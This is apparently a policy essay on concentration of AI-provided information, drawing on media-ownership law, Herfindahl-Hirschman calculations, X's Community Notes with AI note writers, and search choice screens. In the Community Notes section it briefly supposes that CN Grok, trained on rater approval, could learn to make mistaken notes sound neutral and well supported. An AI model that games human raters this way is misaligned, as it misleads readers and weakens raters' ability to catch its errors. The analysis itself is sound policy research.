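Competition law mainly protects buyers. When two newspapers merge, a regulator checks whether the merged company could raise prices for readers or advertisers. Two papers with different readers and advertisers might pass that test, even though one owner would then control most of what a city reads about its mayor.

The best-known American statement of this wider concern comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). The Associated Press, a news agency whose members were newspapers, had bylaws that stopped members from selling news to outsiders and made it hard for their local competitors to join. The court ruled that the bylaws broke antitrust law and rejected the publishers' defense that the First Amendment's guarantee of press freedom protected them. The court wrote that the amendment is based on the assumption that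 the public needs information from "diverse and antagonistic sources", and that it gives nobody a right to combine to keep others from publishing.

The AP's position resembled that of a widely shared AI model. Papers with 96 percent of morning circulation used its service, and the trial court called it "the chief single source of news for the American press". Several competing papers in a city could all print the same AP report. The court's remedy, which opened the AP to its members' rivals, helped new papers but probably spread AP reports further. Letting every app use one good model would likewise help small companies compete without giving the public another independent source.

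In 1975 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, barred newspaper owners from acquiring a radio or television station in the same community. The FCC had found no pattern of abuse by owners who already had both, and studies of their effects were inconclusive. It adopted the rule anyway because it thought even a small gain in diversity was worth pursuing. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Federal Communications Commission v. National Citizens Committee for Broadcasting* (1978). The court accepted that evidence of abuse is hard to collect, and that the FCC could reasonably think it "unrealistic to expect true diversity" from a newspaper and a station with the same owner.

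This reasoning fits AI models, because an owner could slant a small share of answers for months before anyone collected enough of them to prove it. But the FCC was much more cautious about breaking up existing businesses. It ordered a sale in only 16 cases, where one company owned a community's only daily paper and either its only broadcast station or its only television station. Elsewhere, it decided that a hoped-for gain in diversity didn't justify disrupting a service people relied on, and the court agreed. By the same logic, a regulator would need less evidence to stop a platform from introducing its own model as the default than to remove one that people already use.

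The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker developed the argument most fully. His *Media Concentration and Democracy* (2006) gives three main reasons to oppose concentrated ownership. One is that a democracy should spread the power to shape public opinion widely, as it does votes. His earlier article, *Media Concentration* (2002), gives the example of Silvio Berlusconi, who bought Italy's three main private television networks and used them to win power twice. On this view, critics don't have to show that an owner raised prices or lied, because having so much influence is itself the problem.

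Baker's next reason is safety. It is harder for a government or company to buy or intimidate the press when there are many independent owners, and when those owners have no other businesses to threaten. President Nixon, for example, planned to make trouble for the *Washington Post*'s broadcast licenses after the paper exposed Watergate. Grok's owner is now part of the same group as the rocket company SpaceX, which depends on government contracts and launch licenses. An administration that disliked Grok's answers could threaten those.

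The remaining reason is quality. Baker expects owners who live among their readers, or who are journalists themselves, to spend more on reporting that doesn't pay for itself. This argument applies less well to AI, since no local owner could afford to train a leading model. But an owner's motives still matter, because a company has little commercial reason to pay for extra accuracy if users can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

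### The case for leaving owners alone

The media scholar Benjamin Compaine thinks these fears are exaggerated. Reason's *There Is No Media Monopoly…* quotes a paper in which he writes that, apart from a few anecdotes, nothing suggests that managers of large media companies promote or suppress a political ideology. Technology Liberation Front (2005), a blog on technology policy, says the same paper found no consistent fall in standards when chains or conglomerates own the outlets. The Cato Institute pointed to the growth in choice and thought the real problem was "information overload". Most American households could pick from six or fewer local television stations in 1979, but by the early 2000s the average household had about 100 cable or satellite channels.

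Large organizations can also afford things that small ones can't. The trial court in the AP case found that no single newspaper could afford to gather all the world's news. A large AI developer can spend more than a small one on testing, less common languages and licenses to use news articles.

The evidence on newspapers doesn't settle the argument. Baker describes most research on newspaper ownership as very poor. He thinks it arguably shows a slight benefit from independent owners, but says quality varies more among papers with the same type of owner than between types.

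Compaine argues that outlets with a common owner need not share the same views, but this point is weaker for AI. A chain of 50 newspapers has 50 newsrooms, while a company can put the same trained model into 50 apps. Grok's answers often contradict Musk, which supports Compaine's view that owners don't always get the coverage they want, but Grok's users still all depend on one system.

The argument about choice is stronger, since anyone who distrusts Grok can open another chatbot or a news site within seconds. However, having many sources available doesn't mean that many people use them. Baker makes a similar point about small dissenting publications, which have often exposed abuses to little effect because more influential outlets ignored the story.

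### What counts as too concentrated?

Competition regulators usually start with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To calculate it, they square each supplier's percentage share of a market and add the results. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and one with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. Baker explains that regulators consider a market unconcentrated below 1,000 and highly concentrated above 1,800.

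Compaine calculated a concentration index of just 268 for the whole American media industry. Baker objected that this calculation treats very different products as substitutes, even though someone who wants local news from the *New York Times* won't switch to a Disney film. He gave the example of ten equal companies, nine of which deliver content while the tenth creates all of it. The index would be only 1,000, yet one company would control everything people see. He also pointed out that, by Compaine's own figures, the combined share of the four largest media companies had risen from 18.8 to 24.1 percent by 1997.

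Grok's share depends just as much on how we define the market. It is tiny if the market is all news and reference material, but large if the market is only the checks visible under a post on X. Economists often define a market by whether customers would switch after a small price rise. Grok's replies cost most users nothing, so a better test is whether people would switch if its answers became slightly less accurate. Many would not notice and so would not switch, which is a reason to treat checks on X as a separate market.

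In 2003 the FCC tried to adapt the HHI to measure the variety of viewpoints. Its Diversity Index gave each type of media a weight based on a survey of where people got local news, then divided that weight equally among the outlets of that type. In New York, a community college's television station received more weight than the company that owned the *New York Times* and a radio station. A federal appeals court rejected the FCC's use of the index in 2004, writing that accepting such a result would require it to "abandon both logic and reality". An index that gave Grok the same weight as a bot that hardly anyone tags would repeat this mistake.

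Germany measures actual viewing. Its Interstate Media Treaty presumes that a company has dominant power over public opinion if its television channels average a 30 percent audience share over a year, or 25 percent if it also dominates a related media market. The company may then have to sell some of its holdings or give airtime to independent producers. This rule applies even if the company grew by attracting viewers rather than buying competitors.

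The German system is much harder to apply across different media. In 2006 the country's media concentration commission opposed a bid by the newspaper publisher Axel Springer for the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1. It reached its decision by converting Springer's newspaper readership into an equivalent television audience. German courts later ruled the decision unlawful. A regulator who wanted to include AI models would need a similar conversion, but there is no agreed way to compare a minute of television with a chatbot's answer.

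In the United Kingdom, ministers can intervene in a media merger on public interest grounds, which include accurate news and a sufficient plurality of views or owners. In 2025 the government extended these powers to online news publications. Ofcom, the communications regulator, advises on plurality but has no fixed limit. It assesses which sources are available, how much people use them and how much influence they have, as well as factors such as editorial independence.

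Ofcom also looks at how many sources each person uses, which the HHI does not measure. If half of a country's people get all their news from one source and the other half get all theirs from another, the HHI is 5,000. It is also 5,000 if everyone divides their time equally between the two sources, even though everyone can then compare them. The HHI would therefore not show the danger if each political party's supporters settled on their own bot.

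The European Media Freedom Act applies a weaker version of this approach and sets no maximum share. Since August 2025, Article 22 has required every EU member state to have rules for assessing media mergers that could significantly affect pluralism and editorial independence. Officials must consider the likely effect on public opinion, including online, the safeguards for editors, and whether the businesses could survive without the merger. The act can also cover deals involving online platforms that give access to media content.

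### American limits are disappearing

In 2017 the FCC decided to repeal the ban on owning a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same community, and the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the repeal in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021). The Court held that the FCC had made a reasonable judgment on limited evidence, not that diversity of ownership was unimportant. It had also deferred to the FCC's judgment in 1978, when it upheld the ban. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down another rule, which had generally stopped a company from owning two of the four highest-rated television stations in a local market.

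In August 2026 the FCC voted two to one to repeal its national cap, which had barred any company from owning television stations that together reached more than 39 percent of households. It will now review large deals case by case. The FCC (2026) argued that streaming services reach over 80 percent of American adults without any such limit. The Washington Examiner's *FCC removes TV broadcasters' market share cap* reports that the agency had already waived the cap to let Nexstar buy Tegna, another broadcaster, for $6.2 billion.

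Courts may overturn the FCC's repeal of the national TV ownership cap. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, Gomez (2026) dissented, arguing that Congress had set the cap and only Congress could change it. *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that opponents have asked one federal appeals court to suspend the decision and that trade groups have challenged it in another. *TV Cap Lawsuits Offer Radio a Legal Preview* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that the FCC is also due to vote on radio ownership limits on December 17.

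The FCC's comparison of broadcasters with streaming services shows that broadcasters face limits their digital competitors do not. Congress could remove that difference by limiting the digital companies too, but current policy is moving toward loosening the limits on broadcasters. Anyone who wanted to cap the share of the American public that an AI model reaches would therefore have few existing limits to extend.

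### Counting models instead of brands

Suppose three services answer all the fact-checking requests on a platform, with shares of 70, 20 and 10 percent. The HHI is 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400, three times the threshold regulators use for a highly concentrated market.

Suppose that B runs on A's model. A flaw in that model can affect 90 percent of requests, so the shares are in effect 90 and 10, and the index is 8,100 + 100 = 8,200. Counting the brands as separate suppliers therefore understates the concentration. Combining suppliers with shares *a* and *b* adds 2*ab* to the index, because (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*. Here the increase is 2 × 70 × 20 = 2,800.

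The full 2,800 applies only if A and B always make the same mistakes. B may have its own system prompt or search tool, which would make some of its mistakes different. We can adjust the HHI for this by using the variance of the misled share, the fraction of users with a wrong answer. If every service is wrong with probability *p* and they make mistakes independently, that variance is *p*(1 − *p*) × HHI/10,000. If A's and B's mistakes have a correlation of *r*, the index should rise by 2*abr*. With a correlation of 0.6, the index would be 5,400 + 1,680 = 7,080.

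Models from separate companies also share mistakes. If every pair of services has the same correlation *r*, the adjusted index is

HHI + *r*(10,000 − HHI).

Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39. A market of nine services with equal shares would have an ordinary HHI of 1,111, and a competition regulator would consider it only moderately concentrated. If the services were as correlated as Kohli's models, the adjusted index would be about 4,580, the same as for a market with 2.2 equal and independent services. The correlation for posts on X could be higher or lower.

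Shared errors are only one danger, and the others require different groupings. Suppose A and C have the same owner, and B and C search the same index of web pages.

| What we count | Shares | HHI | What it helps to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brands | 70, 20, 10 | 5,400 | How much choice users seem to have |
| Models | 90, 10 | 8,200 | Shared errors |
| Owners | 80, 20 | 6,800 | Capture through prompts |
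| Search indexes | 70, 30 | 5,800 | Planted pages |

The owner of A and C also trains the model that B uses, so a slant in training could reach every user. The index for this kind of capture is 10,000, even though the platform displays three brands.

Services with separate models and search indexes may still depend on the same publishers. Interface's *From Crisis to Renewal* (2026), a policy brief from a European think tank, describes a small test of four AI tools on 100 British news questions. One outlet received 34 percent of the tools' citations of journalism, which adds 34², or 1,156, to the HHI for news sources.

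### Three problems with the fit

An AI model resembles both a newspaper and a telephone company, which the law treats differently. A newspaper chooses what to print, while a telephone company carries everyone's calls and does not control their content. The model writes its own sentences, as a newspaper does, but it answers whatever people ask and takes most of its facts from others.

Baker discusses a proposal by the economist Bruce Owen to separate companies that create content from companies that deliver it, and to make the delivery companies serve everyone. American law applied a version of this idea until 1996, when Congress repealed a ban that generally kept telephone companies from owning cable television systems in their own areas. X delivers posts and also fact-checks them through Grok. Under Owen's principle, X would carry the posts and other companies would check them. Users might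 pick a fact-checker from a choice screen.

Most ownership rules apply only when one company buys another, but Grok gained its position because X built it in and people used it. Although xAI bought X in March 2025, Musk already controlled both companies, so rules that depend on a change of control, such as those in the European Media Freedom Act, would probably not cover such a deal.

Germany's audience threshold avoids this problem because it also covers companies that grow without mergers. But a limit on growth would give some users more wrong answers if it moved them away from the most accurate model.

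In the United States, free speech law is probably the greatest obstacle. The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's rule in 1978 largely because radio frequencies are scarce, which means the government has to decide who may broadcast and can take diversity into account. AI models need no license, and one company's model doesn't prevent another from offering its own.

Newspapers have much stronger protection than broadcasters. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in newspapers that had criticized them. The justices described at length the argument that a few owners had come to dominate the press, but still held that the state could not tell editors what to print. A law that required Grok to include an opposing view in its answers might fail for the same reason.

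In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court extended some of this protection to social media. It said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own content rules, and that a state can't interfere simply to create a better balance of views. The court sent the cases back to lower courts without a final decision on the laws, and it left open how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Justice Barrett, in a separate opinion, doubted that the protection would be the same if a company let an AI system decide which posts to remove.

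Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that they do. xAI could argue that Grok's system prompt is an editorial choice, like a newspaper's instructions to its reporters, but that argument is weaker for a sentence that nobody at the company wrote or expected.

Limits on who may own a model would have a better chance in court than rules about what it must output. The AP case shows that antitrust law applies to the press. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. But the justices relied on the risk that China could collect Americans' data and stressed that their decision was narrow, so it gives little support to a limit meant to reduce a company's influence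 over public opinion.

### AI Overviews under European and British law

Europe has more laws that could apply, but Interface finds gaps in all of them. The table lists Interface's main examples for Google's AI Overviews, as of April 2026.

| Law | What it does | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Markets Act | Stops the largest platforms from favoring their own services | Its fixed obligations adapt slowly to AI summaries |
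| EU Digital Services Act | Makes large platforms assess risks to media pluralism before launching new features | German media groups have complained about AI Overviews, without a result so far |
| EU AI Act | Requires developers to summarize their training data | Does not deal with media pluralism |
| UK digital markets law | Lets the competition regulator write specific rules for Google | The proposed rules are narrow and leave out payment to publishers |
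| UK Media Act | Gives public service broadcasters prominence on smart TVs | Does not cover AI answers |
| UK Online Safety Act | Covers illegal and harmful content | Has no equivalent duty on pluralism |

Interface recommends using competition law first because it can work soonest. In October 2025, the British competition regulator gave Google a special status that lets the regulator impose competition rules on the company. By January 2026, the regulator was consulting on requirements for Google to rank publishers fairly in AI Overviews, credit them properly and stop using their content without permission. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025, but complex cases can take up to five years.

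These measures could help pay for the reporting that AI models depend on, but they would do less to reduce epistemic concentration. Even if Google credited and paid every publisher, its model would still write the summary that most searchers read first. Interface also proposes tracking error rates and the variety of outlets that summaries cite, which would at least show whether the answers were improving.

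The competition measures also concern Google and would not apply to Grok. In October 2024 the European Commission decided that X was not an important enough route between businesses and customers to fall under the strictest rules of the Digital Markets Act. The Digital Services Act does apply to X, so its duty to assess risks to media pluralism is probably the most relevant European rule for Grok. The Act requires X to reduce the serious risks it identifies, but it doesn't limit how many people may rely on one model.

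Ofcom already has a way to measure plurality but has announced no plan to apply it to AI answers. In its AI strategy, Ofcom (2026) notes that reliance on a few global AI providers is growing, and says it is studying the effects on competition and financial resilience. Its planned work on broadcasting and media includes no project on the plurality of AI answers, although it is preparing a research paper on how generative AI affects search. Its formal investigation into Grok concerns sexualized images, not plurality. To measure plurality properly, Ofcom would need to know how many requests each service answers and which model and search index each one uses, and the companies hold most of that information.

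## Can human raters keep AI-written corrections in check?

X posts Grok's replies without human approval, but an AI-written Community Note appears under a post only if human raters accept it. Raters have blocked false AI notes, and on average they like AI notes at least as much as human ones. But the rating system has not kept notes coming from a wide range of sources. By September 2026, X's own accounts were writing more than half of the notes displayed on the platform.

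### How X decides which notes to display

A contributor writes a short note on a post, and other contributors rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X doesn't simply count these ratings. Its software codes them as 1, 0.5 and 0, and *Community Notes by X*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes how it models each one as a sum of four terms:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

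Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The note's score, *i*ₙ, measures how helpful people find the note beyond what their viewpoints would explain.

The method, called matrix factorization, takes a huge, mostly empty table of raters and notes and looks for the values that best predict the ratings people gave. It infers viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without labels for who is on the left or the right. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) explain that negative values in practice correspond to left-leaning raters and positive values to right-leaning ones. According to Indicator, a note generally needs a score of about 0.4 before X displays it.

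Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (*i*ᵤ = 0), and viewpoints are −1 on the left and 1 on the right. Two notes each get 80 ratings from the left and 20 from the right. Of each note's 100 ratings, 80 are "helpful" and 20 are "not helpful".

| | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | Note's viewpoint | Note's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
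| Note A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | −0.5 | 0.3 | Hidden |
| Note B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 0 | 0.6 | Displayed |

For note A, the model has to predict 1 for raters on the left and 0 for raters on the right, so 0.2 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 1 and 0.2 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 0. Adding the two equations gives note A a score of *i*ₙ = 0.3. Each side gives note B an average rating of 0.8, so its viewpoint is 0 and its score is 0.6. Note B scores higher because it appeals to both sides, even though the two notes are equally popular overall.

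The real model also applies a fixed penalty that pulls every score toward zero, with the most effect on notes that have few ratings. If the penalty worked like five extra ratings exactly at the baseline, note B would score 0.3 after five ratings, 0.4 after ten and 0.57 after 100, even if its level of approval never changed. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, X's own engineers (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) put the minimum in practice at about ten ratings.

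This system measures agreement rather than accuracy. In June 2026 a rumor spread that officials had rigged the vote count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement all disputed it. People and bots both wrote notes, and DiResta counted fifty that tried to debunk the rumor, but none of them appeared. The same rule would let a false note through if both sides found it convincing.

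*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) also points out that the Community Notes scoring model gives all raters equal influence once it has allowed for their viewpoints, so someone who opens every source counts no more than someone who glances at the note.

### How bots joined

In July 2025 X announced that outside developers could submit AI note writers. Gizmodo reported that the AI writers would write practice notes first, and that human reviewers would still have to approve any later notes. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) argued for this division of labor, in which people and models both write notes but only people decide which ones appear. Several of the paper's authors worked on Community Notes at X.

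X admitted the first AI writer on September 2, 2025. According to Miller and colleagues, the entry test covers a bot's 50 most recent practice notes. At least 95 percent must have working links, and at least 98 percent must pass a check for abuse. Another model then predicts whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, 32 published notes for rating, and 19 of those are still active.

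A bot's daily limit depends on its "hit rate", which is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the total. A hit rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows 500. This discourages spam, but it also rewards bots for choosing posts that raters are likely to agree on.

Human contributors can write notes on any post, but bots can write them only on posts in feeds that X supplies. X builds these feeds from users' requests for notes and other signs of doubt, including replies such as "@grok is this true?" A question to Grok can therefore lead to two AI answers: a reply within about a minute and perhaps a note some hours later.

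The outside bots use various models. Nathan Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes one built with Perplexity and Claude. *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* describes another, still in testing, that uses Claude Opus and doesn't write a note when the fact-check it finds is about a slightly different claim. Li and Bakker's bot used Grok to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to write.

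X went further in February 2026 with Collaborative Notes. When an established contributor requests a note, an AI model drafts one, and other contributors rate it or suggest improvements. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* quotes X as saying that the system reviews this input and "decides whether the new version is a meaningful improvement". So contributors influence the wording, but the system decides which suggestions to use. Contributors who start from a draft may also be less likely to notice when it answers the wrong claim.

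### Do raters prefer AI notes?

Li and Bakker ran their bot on X from November 2025 to January 2026, and it published 1,614 notes. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. X displayed 13 percent of the bot's notes and 18 percent of the human ones.

X gave the bot access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, which put the bot at a disadvantage. On posts that received both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. Early notes collect more ratings, and the penalty in the scoring model holds back notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker therefore also compared individual ratings. On the scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, and left-leaning raters gave them a similar advantage. Among right-leaning raters, the advantage was only about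 0.01.

Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes get better average ratings across the political spectrum, but the benefit is tiny on the right, and a note needs support from both sides. In another test, they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. With these scores, 2.4 percent of AI notes and 1.9 percent of human notes would have passed the threshold, a difference that could be due to chance.

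Raters can also tick reasons for their ratings. They were more likely to say that AI notes had good sources, and less likely to call them argumentative, than human notes. But among ratings that were less than fully favorable, they marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often (24.0 and 22.6 percent). The bot's advantage seems to come from its sourcing and tone rather than from fewer factual mistakes. The bot had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

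*AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), from the American think tank R Street Institute, covers all the AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026. It found 24 active accounts, which wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4 percent of the total. X displayed 18.0 percent of the AI notes, compared with 8.9 percent of human notes.

R Street compared notes on different posts, so its result doesn't necessarily contradict Li and Bakker's figures. The feeds directed bots to posts that many users had already questioned, while people also wrote notes on obscure posts that few raters would see. In 17.6 percent of human notes, the writer judged the post not misleading, so X could not display those notes. Excluding them raises the human rate to about 10.9 percent.

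Among notes that had received a final verdict, R Street also found that raters judged 88.8 percent of the AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5 percent of the human ones. However, only about one in five AI notes and one in eight human notes had received one. The rest were mostly waiting for more ratings or held back by a filter that blocks notes with one-sided support. R Street estimates that if people rated the 7,040 AI notes that had simply lacked attention, another 6,193 would be displayed. That estimate is probably too high, since raters may have skipped many of those notes because they weren't very useful.

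Bots can also withdraw a failing note before raters finish rejecting it. X's own note-writing bot checks its notes' ratings every minute and can delete a note after as few as three ratings. If other bots withdrew notes early during R Street's study, the verdict figures would leave out some of their failures.

Both studies found that AI models are poor at judging whether a post needs a correction. In R Street's data, "Note not needed" accounted for half of the unhelpful ratings of AI notes. In one case, a bot correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke.

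Neither study had experts check whether the notes were true. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 97 percent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but it came out before X allowed AI writers. So we know that raters approve of AI notes, but not how often they approve false ones.

### Which half of the notes?

Indicator found that AI writers wrote 11 percent of the notes rated helpful in December 2025 and about 18 percent in early January. It also found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

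That figure covers only notes that passed the rating process and appeared under posts. Most proposed notes never appear, so the figure doesn't show that eight bots wrote half of all proposed notes. It also leaves out Grok's replies, and few of the posts that users question display a note.

Even so, authorship of helpful notes became much more concentrated. Human note writing was already uneven in 2024, when the most active 7.5 percent of authors wrote half of the helpful notes, Indicator reports. But with at least 30,000 people writing notes each month, that was more than 2,000 authors. Two years later, eight accounts wrote as large a share.

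In May, Indicator described the people behind the bots as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. Miller and colleagues revealed in a September paper that X itself operates the largest writer. This "Community Writer" runs through several accounts and wrote 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of displayed notes in June 2026. In September, according to DiResta (2026) in *Briefing*, six accounts powered by the Community Writer produced more than 90 percent of all AI-written notes and 55 percent of all notes rated helpful.

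Counting accounts therefore understates how concentrated the writing is. If the six accounts were separate writers of equal size, they would add about 500 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for displayed notes. As one operator, they add 55², or 3,025, which alone is well above the 1,800 threshold for high concentration.

X's engineers say that the Community Writer follows the same rules as every other bot and gets its posts through the same public interface. They have also published its code. But DiResta notes that X runs its own models and can search its own posts without charge, while her bot would need paid access to do the same. Her bot also can't open many state and local government websites, which block automated visitors, so it often has to wait for a journalist to report what an official has already said.

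Early success brings further advantages. A bot with at least 100 more helpful notes than unhelpful ones over 90 days can use the largest feed, where posts arrive sooner, and see ratings as they come in. It can then write notes sooner, and earlier notes tend to collect more ratings. In June, when the Community Writer and another AI writer both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer proposed its note first 95 percent of the time.

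Users have benefited from AI note writers. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed each day has risen 86 percent since AI writers arrived. Among posts with a displayed note, 42 percent had no human-written note. X's engineers infer that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. That may be true of some posts, but on others perhaps no human would have written a note anyway, in which case the AI added a correction without replacing a volunteer. R Street also found that the number of human-written notes stayed fairly stable through March 2026.

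People still cover subjects that AI writers miss. About a quarter of the posts on which a human note succeeded in June never entered the largest feed available to AI writers.

### What the raters can't veto

Raters can stop a bad note from appearing under a post, but they can't always stop it from spreading. In October 2025 an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note wrongly saying that MSNBC's new video of a large protest in Boston came from 2017. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that the note never won approval, but that screenshots of the draft circulated and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted. CJR also reports that the bot eventually corrected itself. Indicator found that by November it was the most prolific contributor in the program.

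Raters also can't approve a note that nobody proposes. In June the Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes but submitted only about 40,000, and X displayed about 3,600 of those. X's software discarded the other roughly 200,000 drafts before any contributor could see them. Most were probably poor, and X's engineers reasonably want to save raters' time. But an owner who wanted to protect certain people or subjects could have the software discard drafts about them without the raters knowing. There is no evidence that X has done this, and human contributors could still write the missing notes, but that protection depends on enough of them continuing to write notes.

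When thousands of people write notes, their interests decide which topics and languages get corrections. Indicator found that the bots' output depends on how their operators set them up. A single change to the Community Writer's settings could leave a country's elections with far fewer corrections.

The Community Writer also uses the same family of models as the chatbot its notes might correct. It drafts notes with Grok 4.20 and CN Grok, a version X trained on data about what raters had found helpful. Another customized Grok model predicts whether raters will like each draft. Different companies' models share many errors, and two versions of Grok are likely to share at least as many. The Grok chatbot sometimes cites Community Notes, as it did for the fake airport video. If another Grok model drafted the note, the note and the chatbot's answer look like separate confirmation, although the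 raters may be the only independent check.

Raters may be using Grok themselves. X labels AI notes on the rating form, but nobody has measured how often raters trust the label, distrust it or ask a chatbot for advice. There is some evidence that writers use Grok, as 2.6 percent of the human-written notes in Li and Bakker's sample cited a Grok page as a source.

Raters who consult a chatbot may approve more false notes if the chatbot makes the same errors as the AI that wrote them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 AI notes are false, and that raters who check for themselves approve half of the true notes and a tenth of the false ones. They would approve 45 true notes and one false one, so about 2 percent of displayed notes would be false. Now suppose the raters ask a chatbot, which repeats the error in six of the ten false notes, and they treat those six like true ones.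 They would approve an average of 3.4 false notes, raising the false share of displayed notes to 7 percent. The raters would still remove some errors, but mainly those the chatbot didn't share.

Training a model to win approval adds to this risk. CN Grok learns to write in ways raters have liked before, which should improve its sourcing and tone. It could also learn to make a mistaken note sound neutral and well supported. Raters who check the links would catch some of these mistakes, but the system can't distinguish their ratings from those of raters who don't.

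The arrangement therefore protects against mistakes better than a bot that publishes its verdicts without review. Outsiders can also examine it unusually well, because X releases its notes, ratings and scoring code. R Street, Indicator, and Li and Bakker all relied on that data. The code also made it possible to identify the accounts X runs. The published prompt for CN Grok is less informative, because most of the model's behavior comes from its training.

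Human rating is a much weaker safeguard against epistemic concentration. X writes most of the notes people see, decides which posts bots may write about, sets their quotas and maintains the formula that turns ratings into a verdict. Outside bots can compete, but by September they supplied less than a tenth of AI-written notes. Even the best AI writers depend on other organizations' reporting. R Street found that AI notes often cited Reuters, the BBC, Snopes and PolitiFact. The 29 professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) thought that AI note writers could support their work but not replace it.

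## How could the supply of AI answers be made more plural?

Offering people a choice of AI models would probably achieve less than it seems, because most people keep the platform's default. Showing a second company's verdict beside the default model's, and requiring owners to disclose changes to their models, would help even if nobody switched. Publicly funded models and models that present several viewpoints could also help, but each addresses only some of the dangers.

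### Choice screens

A choice screen asks people to pick a service instead of giving them a default. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), is considering one that could include AI assistants. Under its plan, published in September (CMA, 2026), Google would have to offer people a choice of search services when they first use an Android phone or open Chrome, and prompt them to choose again every year. Assistants such as ChatGPT could be listed if they met technical and security standards, and every listed service would have to credit publishers fairly.

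*Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the screen would show up to 12 services and that people could try a rival for at least a week before deciding. The CMA expects to decide by the end of 2026. It was still studying the responses on November 5, according to *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* (Wraight, 2026).

Earlier choice screens for search engines had mixed results. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) found that changes to default settings cut Google's share by less than one percentage point in the European Economic Area, but by more than ten in Russia and Turkey. The European and Russian measures both used choice screens, according to VoxEU. Russians already had Yandex, a popular domestic search engine, so a screen may work much better where people know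 a strong rival. KGI (2026), a policy institute at Georgetown University, told the CMA that newer European measures had reduced the shares of Google Search and Chrome by less than 2 percent, and that it expected only marginal changes in Britain.

An experiment with 2,354 desktop users in the United States helps explain why. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) asked one group of Google users which search engine they wanted, and only 1.2 percent chose Bing. They offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks before making the same choice. Of the Google users in that group, 58 percent accepted, and a third of those, or about 19 percent of the group's Google users, kept Bing afterwards. Most of those who kept it said it was better than they had expected.

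Another group was offered $10 to switch to Bing for two days, with no reminder to switch back. Two months later, 46 percent of those who had accepted were still using it. Many preferred it by then, but 42 percent of those who stayed said they had forgotten or were too lazy to switch back.

Allcott and colleagues used these results to model the American desktop market, treating Google and Bing as the only suppliers. The table adds the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for each outcome.

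| Policy | Bing's share | HHI | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 11% | 8,042 | None |
| Choice screen when people install Chrome | 12.3% | 7,843 | Small gain |
| Bing as everyone's first default, with a choice screen later | 26% | 6,152 | Almost none |
| Bing as the default on all browsers | 50% | 5,000 | Loss of $73 per person per year |

The delayed screen reduces concentration more than nine times as much as the immediate one, because people have tried Bing before they choose. The CMA's trial week uses part of this idea, but people would have to volunteer for it. A platform with several AI models could instead start each new user on a randomly chosen one and ask for a decision a few weeks later. Many people might not mind, since a payment of $1 was enough to raise Bing's share to 31 percent in the experiment.

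A less encouraging result came when the researchers made Bing worse for some participants by reversing the order of its results. People noticed and rated it lower, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 points, which could be chance. If people react this weakly to search results they can see are bad, they may be even less likely to abandon a fact-checker whose mistakes they can't see.

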